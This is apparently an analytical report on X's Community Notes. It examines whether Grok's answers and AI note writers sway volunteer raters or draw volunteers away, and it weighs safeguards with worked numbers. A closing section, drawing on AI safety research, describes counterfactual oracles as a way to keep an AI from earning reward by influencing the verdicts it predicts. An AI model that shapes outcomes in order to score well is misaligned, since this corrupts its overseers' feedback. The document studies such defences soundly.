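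This result is fairly precise, but it concerns the number of questions, not Grok's answers. If raters followed Grok closely, an answer of "false" would help a note that called the post misleading, and an answer of "true" would hurt it. Grok gives the two verdicts about equally often, so these effects could cancel out. The number of questions would then predict nothing, even though every answer had influenced votes.

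The outcome measure is also coarse. A rise in a note's score from 0.20 to 0.30 would be a large effect, but the note would still need more ratings, so the analysis would record no change. Every post in the comparison had at least one question for Grok, so the study can't show how notes fare on posts where nobody asked Grok anything. The researchers also worked from a random sample of Grok's replies, so their count for each post misses some questions, which tends to hide a real relationship.

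The figure of 44 views has limits too. It covers all of Grok's replies, including jokes and altered pictures, and many of them were under posts that never received a note. Posts with a helpful note averaged 4.2 million views, compared with about 960,000 for posts without any note, so Grok's answers under posts with helpful notes may have had more readers than usual. The figure also excludes raters who asked Grok privately while deciding how to vote. There might be few of them, but they would be much more likely to act on the answer than someone who scrolled past it.

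Finally, the sample covers only the first twelve weeks after Grok began to answer in threads. In that time, 76.8% of the people who used it asked a single question, which looks more like curiosity than habit. Bobek and colleagues write that they cannot determine whether Grok influences the likelihood or speed of the crowd's corrections. Their evidence makes a large effect through public replies unlikely for the spring of 2025. It provides little information about private use, and none about how raters behave now that some have had well over a year to get used to asking.

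### Who gets asked to vote

A platform can affect a verdict without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whom it asks to rate a note. For example, if five supporters of the mayor rate a note and four approve, the note scores only 0.08, because without votes from opponents the formula attributes most of the approval to the raters' viewpoint. If the platform then notifies five opponents and four of them also approve, the score rises to 0.49. If it notifies five more supporters instead, the note stays hidden, even if it is sound.

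When raters choose for themselves, many active ones keep returning to the same people's posts. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed 18.2 million votes on notes about posts by accounts with a known party leaning. As raters cast more votes, the number of different authors whose posts they dealt with levelled off at about 430, compared with about 970 if they had picked posts at random.

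In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulations to test how rater bias affects which notes are shown. They ran X's published algorithm on invented notes of known quality and invented raters of known bias, with the number of votes per note matched to X's real data. When raters preferred notes from their own side, the algorithm hid more good notes and displayed more bad ones. Both errors became rarer when raters preferred notes from the other side.

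This seems to favour notifying people about notes from the opposing camp. But in the same simulations, a preference in either direction made the system easier to manipulate, and the system was most robust when raters ignored a note's leaning. An AI that chose whom to notify would also have to guess people's viewpoints from their earlier votes. If Grok's answers had influenced those votes, they would indirectly influence the choice of future raters too.

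Prompts can redirect volunteers, and Chuai and colleagues found that note-request alerts redirected top writers. A prompt to vote may work differently, though, because voting takes far less effort than writing a note.

### Coordinated and automated votes

Raters sometimes share an influence because they have agreed to work together. Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on community notes* identified five accounts that coordinated during the 2024 election in the United Kingdom. They defended 84 posts by the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. An unusually large share of these notes lost their helpful status. Five people would make up more than a fifth of the raters on a typical human-written note, although notes on a prime minister's posts probably attract many more votes. Indicator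 also found that the group's objections were not always wrong.

Truong and colleagues simulated such campaigns on a larger scale. When about 20% of all raters voted against every good note with a particular leaning, the algorithm displayed almost none of those notes, while other notes were unaffected. As few as 5% could be enough when ordinary raters were polarised or picked notes by their leaning. The system also failed when about 12% of raters opposed good notes of every kind, even without coordinating.

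The breakdown came from the filter that drops raters who disagree too often with the outcome. When there were few bad raters, their votes disagreed with the outcomes and the filter removed them. Once there were enough of them to change the outcomes, their votes matched and the filter kept them. The simulation assumes an extreme case in which bad raters recognise good notes and deliberately vote against them. Real campaigns would have to recruit and keep many thousands of people to reach these shares across all of X.

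Honest raters who all consulted the same AI would generally do much less harm. The uncoordinated raters in the simulation broke the system only if they opposed at least about 70% of good notes, and no current chatbot is wrong that often. But if an AI was consistently wrong about one subject, the people who followed it would vote on that subject much as a coordinated group would. The filter would then credit them for agreeing with the outcome, and could penalise raters who had checked the sources themselves.

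An AI could influence ratings by reaching only the most active raters. About 20% of raters cast some 80% of all votes, according to Nudo and colleagues, and the most active are also the most partisan. When the researchers deleted the votes of the ten most active raters and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, lost their helpful status. They did not test deleting the same number of votes at random, so part of this effect may come from having fewer votes. Even so, ten people's votes can affect the status of thousands of notes, and the median number of views on Grok's replies does not show what those ten people read.

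X allows only people to vote on notes. To join the programme, an account must be at least six months old and have a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules. These conditions make it more expensive to create large numbers of automated raters, but they don't stop a real volunteer from pasting each note into a chatbot and voting as it suggests. In X's data, that vote looks the same as one from somebody who spent ten minutes reading the sources.

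## Whether AI draws volunteers away

Someone who gets an answer from Grok and moves on doesn't vote on a note, unlike a volunteer who pastes every note into a chatbot but still votes. No scoring formula can make up for the missing votes. Activity in Community Notes fell after Grok began answering in threads, but other things changed in the same months. Studies of other volunteer communities disagree about how many people AI has drawn away.

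### How the crowd could shrink

Someone who doubts the burglary post can request a note, write one or ask Grok. Asking Grok is the quickest option, and for most posts it is the only one that produces anything. In the sample that Wack and Warren studied, most posts had no note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. A person who only wants to know whether burglaries have doubled has little reason to do more than ask. But each person who only asks Grok may mean one fewer request, note or rating. If so, more notes fall short of the ratings they need, AI has less of the crowd's work to draw on, and users have even more reason to turn to AI.

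AI may draw away more volunteers from one political side than from the other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. If people who ask Grok also stop rating notes, the lost ratings would come mainly from the right. That would do more damage than an even loss, because the bridging algorithm depends on ratings from both sides.

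Grok is a good substitute for writing notes when people want information, but a poor one when they want others to see a correction. Earlier research cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues suggests that many contributors want to correct their political opponents, which requires an audience. A displayed note has one, but few people see a typical Grok reply.

A simple model shows when a loss of volunteers levels off and when it leads to collapse. Suppose the crowd rates 1,000 notes a month, each volunteer casts ten votes, and the votes fall on notes at random. A note needs ten votes for a verdict. If no note gets a verdict, 60% of volunteers return the next month, and if every note gets one, 90% return. Let $V$ be the number of volunteers, $q$ the share of notes with at least ten votes and $E$ the number of newcomers each month. Then

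$$V_{\text{next month}} = V\,(0.6 + 0.3\,q) + E$$

All the numbers are invented. The table shows where a crowd of 2,500 ends up if AI reduces the number of newcomers.

| Newcomers a month | Volunteers in the long run | Votes per note | Notes with at least ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,500 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 200 | 1,960 | 19.6 | 99% |
| 170 | 430 | 4.3 | 1% |

The first cut, from 250 newcomers a month to 200, shrinks the crowd by about a fifth. The second cut is smaller but removes more than three quarters of the remaining members. Below about 181 newcomers a month, too many notes miss the minimum, volunteers leave because their work produces no verdict, and even more notes then go without one.

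It is impossible to tell from the early figures which of these is happening. After the cut to 200, the crowd shrinks by 15% in the first year and then levels off. After the cut to 170, it shrinks by 13% in the first year, but it drops below 1,000 in the fifth and is close to its final size by the end of that year. Once the crowd has collapsed, returning to the 250 newcomers a month that sustained it originally brings it up to only about 755 volunteers. A full recovery takes more than 252 a month.

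AI note writers can cause the same collapse even if they deter no newcomers. If they double the number of notes to 2,000 and bring no raters, the crowd falls from 2,500 to about 630. A program that proposes few hopeless notes does less harm, and the Community Writer's share of ratings is smaller than its share of helpful notes. Miller and colleagues expect such programs to help keep volunteers, because people find it satisfying to rate a note that goes on display, but they offer no data on this.

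### Activity after Grok's arrival

The most direct test is Zhou and Hou's *From Notes to Bots* (2026). According to Indicator, they estimated what would have happened without Grok by projecting forward the trend from the three months before its launch on X. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings were all below the projection, each by a statistically significant amount. Indicator does not report the sizes of these differences.

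Gizmodo, citing NBC News, reports that the number of notes halved from 120,000 in January 2025 to 60,000 in May. But Grok only began answering in early March, so some of the fall may have happened before then. Gizmodo also lists other likely reasons for it, including slow notes, disputes among contributors and the removal of about a quarter of displayed notes.

Zhou and Hou's design assumes that three months were enough to show where activity was heading. Those months included the inauguration of a US president, which may have produced unusually many disputed posts. Suppose volunteers wrote 100,000 notes in the first month, 120,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. The best-fitting straight line is flat, at about 107,000. If activity then returned to an ordinary 80,000, the estimate would be a 25% loss due to Grok, even if Grok had no effect.

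Two events on X also fell within the period after the launch. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, in March 2025, the month Grok arrived, X began requiring notes to have at least ten ratings to gain helpful status. In late May, a fault briefly made notes invisible, and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. If the fault had lasted a week, it would have lowered the three-month average by only about 3%, so it cannot explain much by itself. The stricter rule might have discouraged writers, but it gives users no obvious reason to make fewer requests. The fall in requests is therefore the part of Zhou and Hou's result that best fits people asking Grok instead, although a quieter news period would also reduce requests.

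Renault, Mosleh and Rand also found that the number of proposed notes fell substantially after Grok's launch. They suggest that AI may be "more of a substitute, rather than complement" for Community Notes, but say their paper offers no evidence of a causal effect. They observed much the same event as Zhou and Hou, so their finding adds little independent support.

If people are replacing notes with AI answers, some of them get a different verdict. Citing the same research, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading.

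Volunteers are more active on posts where people use Grok to check a claim than on posts where they ask it for other information, so AI doesn't look like a simple replacement for volunteers at the level of individual posts. Bobek and colleagues found that 11.2% of the posts users asked Grok about also drew a note request. Of the posts on which users wanted a claim verified, 10.0% received a note, compared with 4.2% of those on which users wanted other information. Verification was still associated with more requests and notes after the researchers controlled for popularity, subject and author.

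This doesn't rule out a loss of volunteers, since a dubious post attracts both people who ask Grok and people who request notes. Without Grok, the same posts might have drawn even more note requests. Someone who gets used to asking Grok may also stop opening Community Notes altogether, which would reduce activity even on posts that nobody asked Grok about.

### Why volunteers stop writing

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that the number of people who write at least one note a month has been around 40,000 since the second half of 2024. By comparison, more than 250,000 people edit Wikipedia in a typical month. Turnover among note writers is high, even though the total is steady. Of the people active in the first half of 2023, 46% were still writing a year later, compared with 40% of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 and 34% of those who started in the first half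 of 2024.

Newcomers have also become less likely to continue. Alexios Mantzarlis, one of the three researchers, wrote in Indicator in 2025 that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. Part of this decline came before Grok, so Grok cannot be its only cause. The decline makes the programme more dependent on new recruits, but X has already opened it to users everywhere and can no longer find them by adding countries. The programme also relies heavily on a few people. In 2024, the most productive 1% of authors wrote 32% of all helpful notes, so losing some of them would matter more than losing thousands of people who write once.

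Volunteers may leave because most notes never appear in public. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared writers whose first note scored just above the display threshold of 0.40 with writers whose first note scored just below it. Notes with such similar scores should be about equally good, so if the first group more often wrote a second note, the reason would probably be that their first note was displayed.

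An earlier version of the study, from 2025, found that displaying a note raised the chance of a second note by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 10.1). It used a note's final score to determine whether X had displayed it. But scores change as votes come in, and many notes that ended below 0.40 had been displayed for a time. A little under half of the notes with a final score between 0.35 and 0.38 had been displayed, compared with more than 90% of those between 0.40 and 0.42.

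The November 2026 version corrects for this. In effect, it divides the jump in second notes at the threshold by the jump in the chance of display. If crossing the threshold raises that chance by only 50 percentage points, a five-point jump in second notes implies a ten-point effect of display. The new estimate is +9.6 points, but the confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5, so the data are also compatible with no effect. As a check, the researchers repeated a simpler version of the analysis at three scores where nothing happens to a note. Those estimates were −2.0, −1.9 and +3.2 points, compared with +5.0 at the real threshold. This pattern is consistent with a modest real effect, but none of the four estimates is statistically significant.

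Even a real effect of this size would explain little of the decline. Mantzarlis reports that the share of notes with helpful status fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. If display raises the chance of a second note by 9.6 points, that 4.9-point drop lowers the overall rate of second notes by about half a point, or by 1.2 points at the top of the confidence interval. The rate actually fell by 13 points between the January 2024 and February 2025 newcomers. Volunteers may still lose heart after a long run of hidden notes, but a study of first notes can't detect that.

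The estimate also helps in judging whether a crowd like this could collapse as the model describes. About 69% of authors whose first note fell just short wrote another. If 69% of the model's volunteers returned without any verdicts, the crowd could collapse only if verdicts raised that figure by about 17 points or more. The estimate of 9.6 points is well below this, but its confidence interval extends above it. The comparison is rough, since writing a second note differs from rating every month, and nobody has made a similar estimate for raters.

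### Extra notes or replacements

Two of X's figures seem to be evidence against AI drawing volunteers away. The number of helpful notes has risen 86% since X admitted AI note writers, and 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as adding to human writing.

The same figures would appear if AI notes had replaced human ones. Suppose 42 of 100 posts with a helpful note have no human proposal. If no volunteer would have written about those 42, AI added coverage of all of them. If volunteers would have covered 30 of them but found an AI note already there, AI added coverage of only 12.

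If volunteers left such posts alone because the AI note satisfied them, as Miller and colleagues believe, then AI replaced human work there. That may be a good use of volunteers' time, especially if they then check something else. But it conflicts with the description of AI notes as purely additional, because a note is additional only where nobody would otherwise have written one.

The growth figure allows a rough estimate. Miller and colleagues start from the last four weeks before X admitted AI note writers, when people wrote all the helpful notes. If people wrote 100 a day then, the total a year later was 186 a day. By that time X's own AI accounts wrote 55% of helpful notes, by DiResta's count, and other AI programs wrote others.

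| Helpful notes a day | Before AI writers | Later, if AI had only added notes | Later, from the reported shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 100 | 100 | at most 84 |
| By AI | 0 | 86 | at least 102 |
| Total | 100 | 186 | 186 |

The number of helpful notes written by people therefore fell by about 16% or more while the total almost doubled. If human output would have stayed level without AI, at least 16 of the 102 AI notes made up for lost human ones, and the other 86 were a net gain. AI replaced fewer human notes than this if human output would have kept shrinking anyway, and more if the approaching midterm elections would have drawn more volunteers.

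Most of the known fall in human-written notes also came before the AI note writers were introduced. The R Street Institute's count for the seven months from September 2025 averages about 56,000 human notes a month, close to the 60,000 that NBC reported for May 2025 and less than half the January figure. The two counts may define a note differently, but they suggest that people had cut back before the AI note writers could discourage them. Grok's answers in threads could have contributed to that earlier fall.

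Indicator puts more weight on the share of visible notes that AI writes, which passed half in May 2026, and describes this as bots taking over fact-checking on X. That share alone can't show that AI is replacing volunteers, because it would also have passed half if people had written as many visible notes as before and AI had written slightly more than they did.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. X could keep AI notes off a random sample of posts for a few weeks and count the human notes those posts receive. If people wrote no more notes on those posts than on others, AI was adding coverage. X has already used random selection in this system, letting the Community Writer submit a second draft on a random 10% of posts.

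The Notable Post Model filters which posts the Community Writer researches. X could compare posts that narrowly passed this filter with posts that narrowly failed, without running a new experiment. The two groups should be similar, except that only posts that passed can receive a Community Writer note on the first attempt. If those posts received fewer human notes, that would be evidence that the Community Writer is replacing human note writers.

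Neither comparison shows what happens to the volunteers afterwards. To find out, X would have to follow people who used to write about subjects that AI now covers well. The crowd as a whole would cover more if they moved on to other posts, but if they left, AI would be filling a gap it had partly caused. X would also need to track their ratings, because a person who stops writing may stop rating too, and AI programs cannot rate in their place.

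### Other volunteer communities

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, is the usual example of a community that lost its users to AI. According to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), the site received 108,563 new questions in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 25,566 in December 2024, a fall of 76.5%. The paper describes AI as having accelerated the decline, not as its only cause.

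Studies that try to isolate ChatGPT's effect give smaller estimates. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared Stack Overflow with other websites and estimated a 25% fall in activity. Xue and colleagues (2026) estimated an average fall of 14%, although an earlier version of their study estimated 2.6%. These estimates cover different periods from the 76.5% figure, so the difference doesn't measure how much of the decline had other causes.

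*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities for practical advice, such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities whose posts a chatbot could less easily replace. In the six months from December 2022, compared with the same months a year earlier, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

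The number of posts could stay steady even as people left if AI-written posts replaced theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this with software that detects AI text. By 2024 and 2025, the share of AI-written posts had grown two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide even the smallest fall that earlier studies had reported for Reddit. The share of AI-written comments showed no such growth.

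They also repeated the main analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when any apparent effect had to be false. At some of these dates, the method found changes as large as the published estimates of ChatGPT's effect, because different kinds of community had already been growing and shrinking at different rates. For example, communities for idle curiosity had been shrinking at about 18% a year before anyone could use ChatGPT, so the 18.3% of posts they lost after the launch, relative to the hobby communities, is not strong evidence that people had switched to AI.

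Zhou and Hou's result needs the same check. X publishes its notes and ratings back to 2021, so researchers could treat an earlier date, such as June 2024, as Grok's arrival, project a trend from the three months before it and see how often activity falls significantly below that trend. If such falls are common, the one after March 2025 is weak evidence that Grok drew volunteers away. The case for replacement becomes much stronger if they are rare, though researchers would still have to account for the new ten-rating rule.

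The Reddit result may not apply to Community Notes. Its main comparison covers only the first six months of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used AI. ChatGPT was also a separate website, while Grok answers under the same post that a volunteer might otherwise check. People come to Reddit partly for other people's company and experience, whereas requesting a note doesn't start a conversation. In that respect Community Notes is closer to Stack Overflow, where people asking questions mostly want a correct answer.

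Lyu and colleagues (2025), cited by Ibrahim and Zaki, found that ChatGPT had only limited effects on contributions to Wikipedia. But a drop in editing would appear late, because people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it. If chatbots answer from its articles and fewer readers visit the site, recruitment could weaken while established editors carry on as before. Community Notes has a similar lag, since newcomers must earn the right to write notes by first rating other people's.

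## Safeguards and what they cost

Most ways of protecting the crowd's verdict from AI influence use up ratings, delay notes or leave posts unchecked. A crowd that is losing volunteers has few ratings to spare. Delay is also a problem. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its helpful note, while most views come in the first hours.

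| Safeguard | Link it acts on | Part of X's published design? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only rating | from notes to verdicts | yes |
| Labels on AI notes | from notes to raters and AI answers | yes, for raters |
| Counting evidence by origin | from notes to AI answers | no |
| Ratings from a sample of users | from votes to verdicts | yes |
| Weighting raters by quality | from votes to verdicts | no |
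| Cap on one operator's share | from AI programs to notes | no, only quotas |
| Random choice of some posts | from requests to checking | no |
| Holdouts | from AI answers to votes | no |
| Scoring AI on uninfluenced verdicts | from verdicts to AI | no |
| Slower retraining | from verdicts to AI | no, apart from one pause |
| Expert audits | the whole loop | no, but outsiders have done some |

### Keeping the vote human

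Li and colleagues proposed letting AI write notes but allowing only people to rate them, because they think trust in a note depends on who evaluates it rather than who drafts it. This rule prevents an AI from approving its own notes, but it doesn't prevent a volunteer from rating notes the way a chatbot suggests.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, says the system assumes that enough diverse and independent people will judge notes in good faith. It advises Meta to leave out countries where organised networks have repeatedly violated that assumption, and expects AI to make such networks easier to run. Li and colleagues suggest checking that each rating account belongs to a different human, using methods that protect privacy. This would keep out fake accounts but would not stop real people from copying verdicts.

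Li and colleagues also suggest helping raters by having two AIs debate a note. One would attack it, looking for misused sources and counter-evidence, the other would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. They concede that such tools can make the same errors as AI writers. If both debaters are versions of Grok and share a false belief about the burglary figures, neither will point out the error.

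One advantage of a tool inside the rating form over a private chatbot is that X could record who used it. X could also ask volunteers to vote both before and after seeing the debate, to measure how far the AI moved each person. This would add a step for volunteers, and some would stick to their first vote out of habit, which would make the AI look less influential than it is.

### Labels that travel with the note

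Miller and colleagues describe a purple label that marks AI notes, but they mention it appearing only on the rating form and on the page with a note's details. A chatbot that cites an AI note can therefore present it as the work of volunteers.

To keep the label in its answers, a chatbot would have to look up each note's author and status, then state whether an AI program wrote the note and whether raters had approved it. This is already partly possible, since the code X released lists the accounts its own team has used for AI writing. In the case of the Boston protest video, the lack of approval mattered more than the AI authorship.

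Labels can't identify a volunteer who drafted a note with a chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that the scoring formula might account for whether a note is human, AI-assisted or fully AI. The AI-assisted category would depend on volunteers honestly disclosing their chatbot use, and those who expect raters to mark down AI text have a reason not to disclose it.

De and colleagues suspect that Collaborative Notes attract so few raters partly because people dislike working on AI drafts, but they did not test this. X could test it by hiding the AI label from a random half of raters for a few weeks, though those raters would then be judging AI notes without knowing it.

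### Counting evidence by its origin

An answer bot that finds a note, a news page and an earlier chatbot reply about the burglary post could trace each one to its original source. If all three rest on the same police table, the bot would count them as one source. It would disregard any item whose information originated in its own earlier output.

Deleting duplicates goes slightly too far, however, because a second AI reading the same source still gives some protection against misreadings, though not against errors in the source. Suppose the police figures are wrong 5% of the time, and an AI that reads them draws the wrong conclusion 10% of the time. One AI's verdict is then right 86% of the time. If two AIs make their reading errors independently and reach the same verdict, that verdict is right 94% of the time. Treating them as two separate investigations would give 97%, which is too high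 because both rely on the same figures.

Li and colleagues propose grouping nearly identical notes so that raters don't have to judge five versions of the same argument. An answer bot could use the same grouping to avoid counting that argument five times. But wording doesn't reliably show where a note came from. Two volunteers who separately found the police table may write almost the same note, and an AI can paraphrase its source so heavily that the two no longer look alike. Following links is more reliable, but it is slower and fails where websites block automated visitors.

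### Asking a sample of users

Some contributors rate notes they come across while using X, while others respond to a notification or a feed of notes that need ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses this difference. X recalculates a note's score from only the ratings it asked for, and if that score differs from the ordinary one by more than a set margin, X doesn't display the note.

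The filter targets coordinated groups, which choose the notes they vote on. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, a group would need 100 times as many accounts to place the same number of votes in the sample. Everyone else could still rate freely, so the crowd would lose no votes. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes. The evidence is a model of an attacker's costs, and the authors do not report how many bad notes the filter has stopped or how many good ones it has blocked.

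The filter works against AI influence only if the people X asks to rate a note have read fewer AI answers than the people who find it in the thread. Suppose an AI answer raises its readers' ratings by 0.2, and that 40% of the people who find the note in the thread have read the answer, compared with 10% of those X asked. The two groups' average scores then differ by 0.06. If 40% of both groups have read it, both averages rise by 0.08 and there is no difference to detect.

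Even a gap of 0.06 is hard to distinguish from chance. With ten ratings from the sample, an approval rate near one half typically varies by about 0.16 by chance. Reducing this variation to 0.03 would take about 280 ratings, far more than most notes receive. A tighter margin would therefore block many sound notes, and Truong and colleagues found in simulations that the algorithm already suppresses a substantial fraction of helpful ones.

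Selvam and colleagues list other checks that X applies. A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then score badly must collect more ratings. This addresses the concentration described in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*. In a third check, X looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns. This could catch some people who paste notes into the same chatbot, but only if they also tend to rate the same notes.

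### Giving better raters more weight

The current formula lets every rater's remaining opinion count equally once it has removed leniency and viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues would change that with one extra number per rater, $\rho_u$:

$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u \times f_n$$

This number, the rater's quality sensitivity, measures how strongly someone's votes follow the estimated quality of notes. The current formula in effect sets it to 1 for everyone. Someone who votes at random or purely by party ends up with a lower value and has less influence on the scores. New raters start near 1, and their value changes as their record grows.

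Goyal and colleagues tested the change on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. For heavily rated notes, it matched the current formula's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, so a result that now takes 50 ratings would take 30 to 37. That would help when raters are scarce. But accuracy here means closeness to the score a note reaches after many ratings, and that score may be wrong.

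*Auditing the Auditors* proposes another two-step method, which first runs X's formula and then uses the variance of each rater's errors. Goyal and colleagues warn that giving more weight to raters with small errors can backfire, because extreme partisans are easy to predict. In their data, this weighting favoured the most ideological raters. Their own method avoids this by rewarding only the part of a vote that follows quality.

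Neither method has an outside measure of quality. If many raters follow the same AI, its verdicts become part of the estimated quality, and the people who follow it look like good judges. Suppose half of a note's raters have read an AI answer that raises their ratings by 0.2. With equal weights, the note's score rises by 0.10. If these readers have a quality sensitivity of 1.5 and the others 0.5, it rises by 0.12. Accounting for sensitivity slightly increases the distortion in this case, when it should reduce it. Goyal and colleagues say that their method weakens naive attacks but does not guarantee protection against strategic ones.

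### Limiting one operator's share

In June 2026 the Community Writer submitted about 1,430 notes a day, almost three times the highest daily quota for a single AI writer, by running several accounts. X's quotas apply to each account separately. To limit how concentrated note-writing is, X would have to count each operator's submissions across all its accounts.

Such a cap would at first remove many helpful notes. Of every 100 helpful notes, the Community Writer produces 52 and everyone else 48. To bring its share down to a third, X would have to drop 28 of the 52, leaving 24 alongside the other writers' 48. A cap of one quarter would remove 36. Other writers might replace some of the lost notes, but on most posts with a helpful AI note, no human has proposed one.

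A milder rule would apply only when notes from two operators had both reached helpful status. It would show the smaller operator's note, so no post would lose its note. Neither rule makes the notes independent if several operators use the same model. The trial by Li and Bakker, for example, relied on Grok for research. A cap by model would address this, but X would need to know which model each outside program uses.

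### Letting chance choose some posts

The Notable Post Model selects posts for the Community Writer. The random sample suggested earlier, 1% of the posts it rejects or about 200 a day, would reveal posts it should have selected. When X retrained the model, each sampled post would represent 100 similar rejected posts.

The volunteer time required depends on how many of the sampled posts lead to submitted notes. In the largest feed, the Community Writer drafts a note on 66% of the posts it considers and submits one on about 8%. At those rates, 200 extra posts a day would produce about 15 notes. But the filters between drafting and submission also predict approval, so they could hide the same mistakes. If X switched them off for the random sample, raters would receive about 130 extra notes a day and would need to cast about 1,300 votes to give each note ten.

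### Holdouts

Unlike these measures, a holdout can show how much Grok's answers influence votes. X would take posts on which someone has asked Grok for a fact-check and randomly divide them into two groups. Grok would answer as usual on the first group. On the second, it would write an answer and store it where nobody could read it. Volunteers would rate the notes on both groups as they normally do.

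Because chance decides which posts get a visible answer, the two groups should be alike on average in popularity, subject and quality of notes. A difference in verdicts too large to be luck must then come from the answers, not from Grok and the raters recognising the same false posts.

In the running example from the theory of performative prediction, volunteers approve 30% of notes when there is no answer and 60% when an answer supports the note with a strength of 0.5. The response strength is therefore

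$$\frac{0.60-0.30}{0.5}=0.6$$

This estimate, unlike one from successive rounds of retraining, stays valid if notes improve over time, because both groups improve together. However, it treats the lack of an answer as equivalent to an answer that gives the note no support. A third group of posts, with answers of a different strength, would show whether approval rises linearly with the strength of the answer.

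The stored answers let X compare posts that received a public "false" verdict from Grok with posts that would have received one. This keeps the effects of "true" and "false" verdicts from cancelling out in the results.

#### How many posts it takes

Suppose 10% of notes become helpful without an answer and 15% with one. To detect this difference, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85)}{(0.15-0.10)^2}\approx 680$$

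posts, with one note on each. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real effect (the significance level). The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the power). The products in the second bracket measure how much the results vary by chance.

| Helpful without answers | Helpful with answers | Posts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
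| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 57,700 |

The last row is relevant because few people may read Grok's replies. An answer that would raise the rate from 10% to 15% if every rater read it would raise it by only about half a percentage point if one rater in ten did.

X has enough posts for either case. Wack and Warren sampled a tenth of Grok questions in early 2026, and these involved 4,565 posts with notes over two months. All Grok questions would therefore have involved at most about 46,000 such posts, or 760 a day. An experiment on the first row could collect enough posts in two days, though X would then have to wait for the verdicts. An experiment on the last row would take at least five months.

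X could also use groups of unequal size. If it hid answers on only 5% of posts, it could detect the five-point difference with about 300 hidden answers and 5,800 visible ones. Fewer people would go without an answer, but collecting the posts would take at least eight days.

#### Leaks, habits and unanswered questions

Raters in the holdout may still come across Grok's verdict in a screenshot or ask a chatbot privately. If a fifth of them do in the running example, approval without a public answer rises from 0.30 to 0.36. The measured difference falls to 0.24 and the apparent response strength to 0.48. X could recover the true values by dividing both figures by the difference in exposure between the groups, here 0.8, but only if it knew what share of each group had seen the answer.

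Many posts also repeat the same claim. Hiding Grok's answer under one burglary post achieves little if the answer appears under ten others, so X would do better to randomize by claim rather than by post. That leaves fewer units to compare, so the experiment would have to run longer.

Alternatively, X could hide the answers from half of the raters instead of from half of the posts. Both groups would then vote on the same notes, so differences between notes would not affect the comparison. If the same people stayed in the holdout for months, the experiment could also detect habits that a short trial misses. The two groups would not be fully separate, because raters who had read an answer could affect a note's status, which everyone sees.

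The main harm is to people who ask for a fact-check and get none. In the experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, so without them some users would go on believing false posts. X could reduce this harm by delaying the answer only until the note had ten ratings, with a time limit because many notes never receive that many.

A holdout measures how much AI answers influence raters, but not whether that influence is good or bad. Raters who read an accurate answer may vote better than they would have alone. To find out, X would need experts to judge a sample of the notes in both groups without knowing which posts had displayed an answer.

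### Scoring the AI on verdicts it could not influence

A developer can also use the stored answers to train or score the AI only on posts where nobody saw what it had written. This idea comes from AI safety research on oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, in which a random event sometimes erases the answer before anyone reads it. The developer rewards the oracle only when this happens, based on how well the erased answer matched the actual outcome. An unread answer can't change the outcome, so the oracle can't earn more reward by trying to influence it.

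For a forecast $p$ of the crowd's verdict $y$, where $y$ is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the rule is

$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}(p-y)^2 & \text{if the answer stayed hidden}\\ 0 & \text{if anyone could read it}\end{cases}$$

In the running example, 30% of the hidden verdicts are approvals, so the AI's best forecast is 0.30. This holds at any response strength and no matter how often the developer retrains, whereas ordinary retraining would raise the forecast to 0.75.

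The AI's public track record then looks poor. Where people can see its forecast of 0.30, they approve 48% of notes, so the forecast seems 18 percentage points too low. A developer who adjusted the forecasts to match these public verdicts would restart the feedback loop.

Training data also become scarce. If X hid 5% of answers, 760 posts a day would yield at most about 14,000 usable posts a year. That may be enough for a small model, since Wu and colleagues trained theirs on 2,713 notes. Votes from people who happened not to see a visible answer would not be a good substitute, because those people differ from Grok's readers in politics and interest. Their votes would not show what the readers would have done without Grok.

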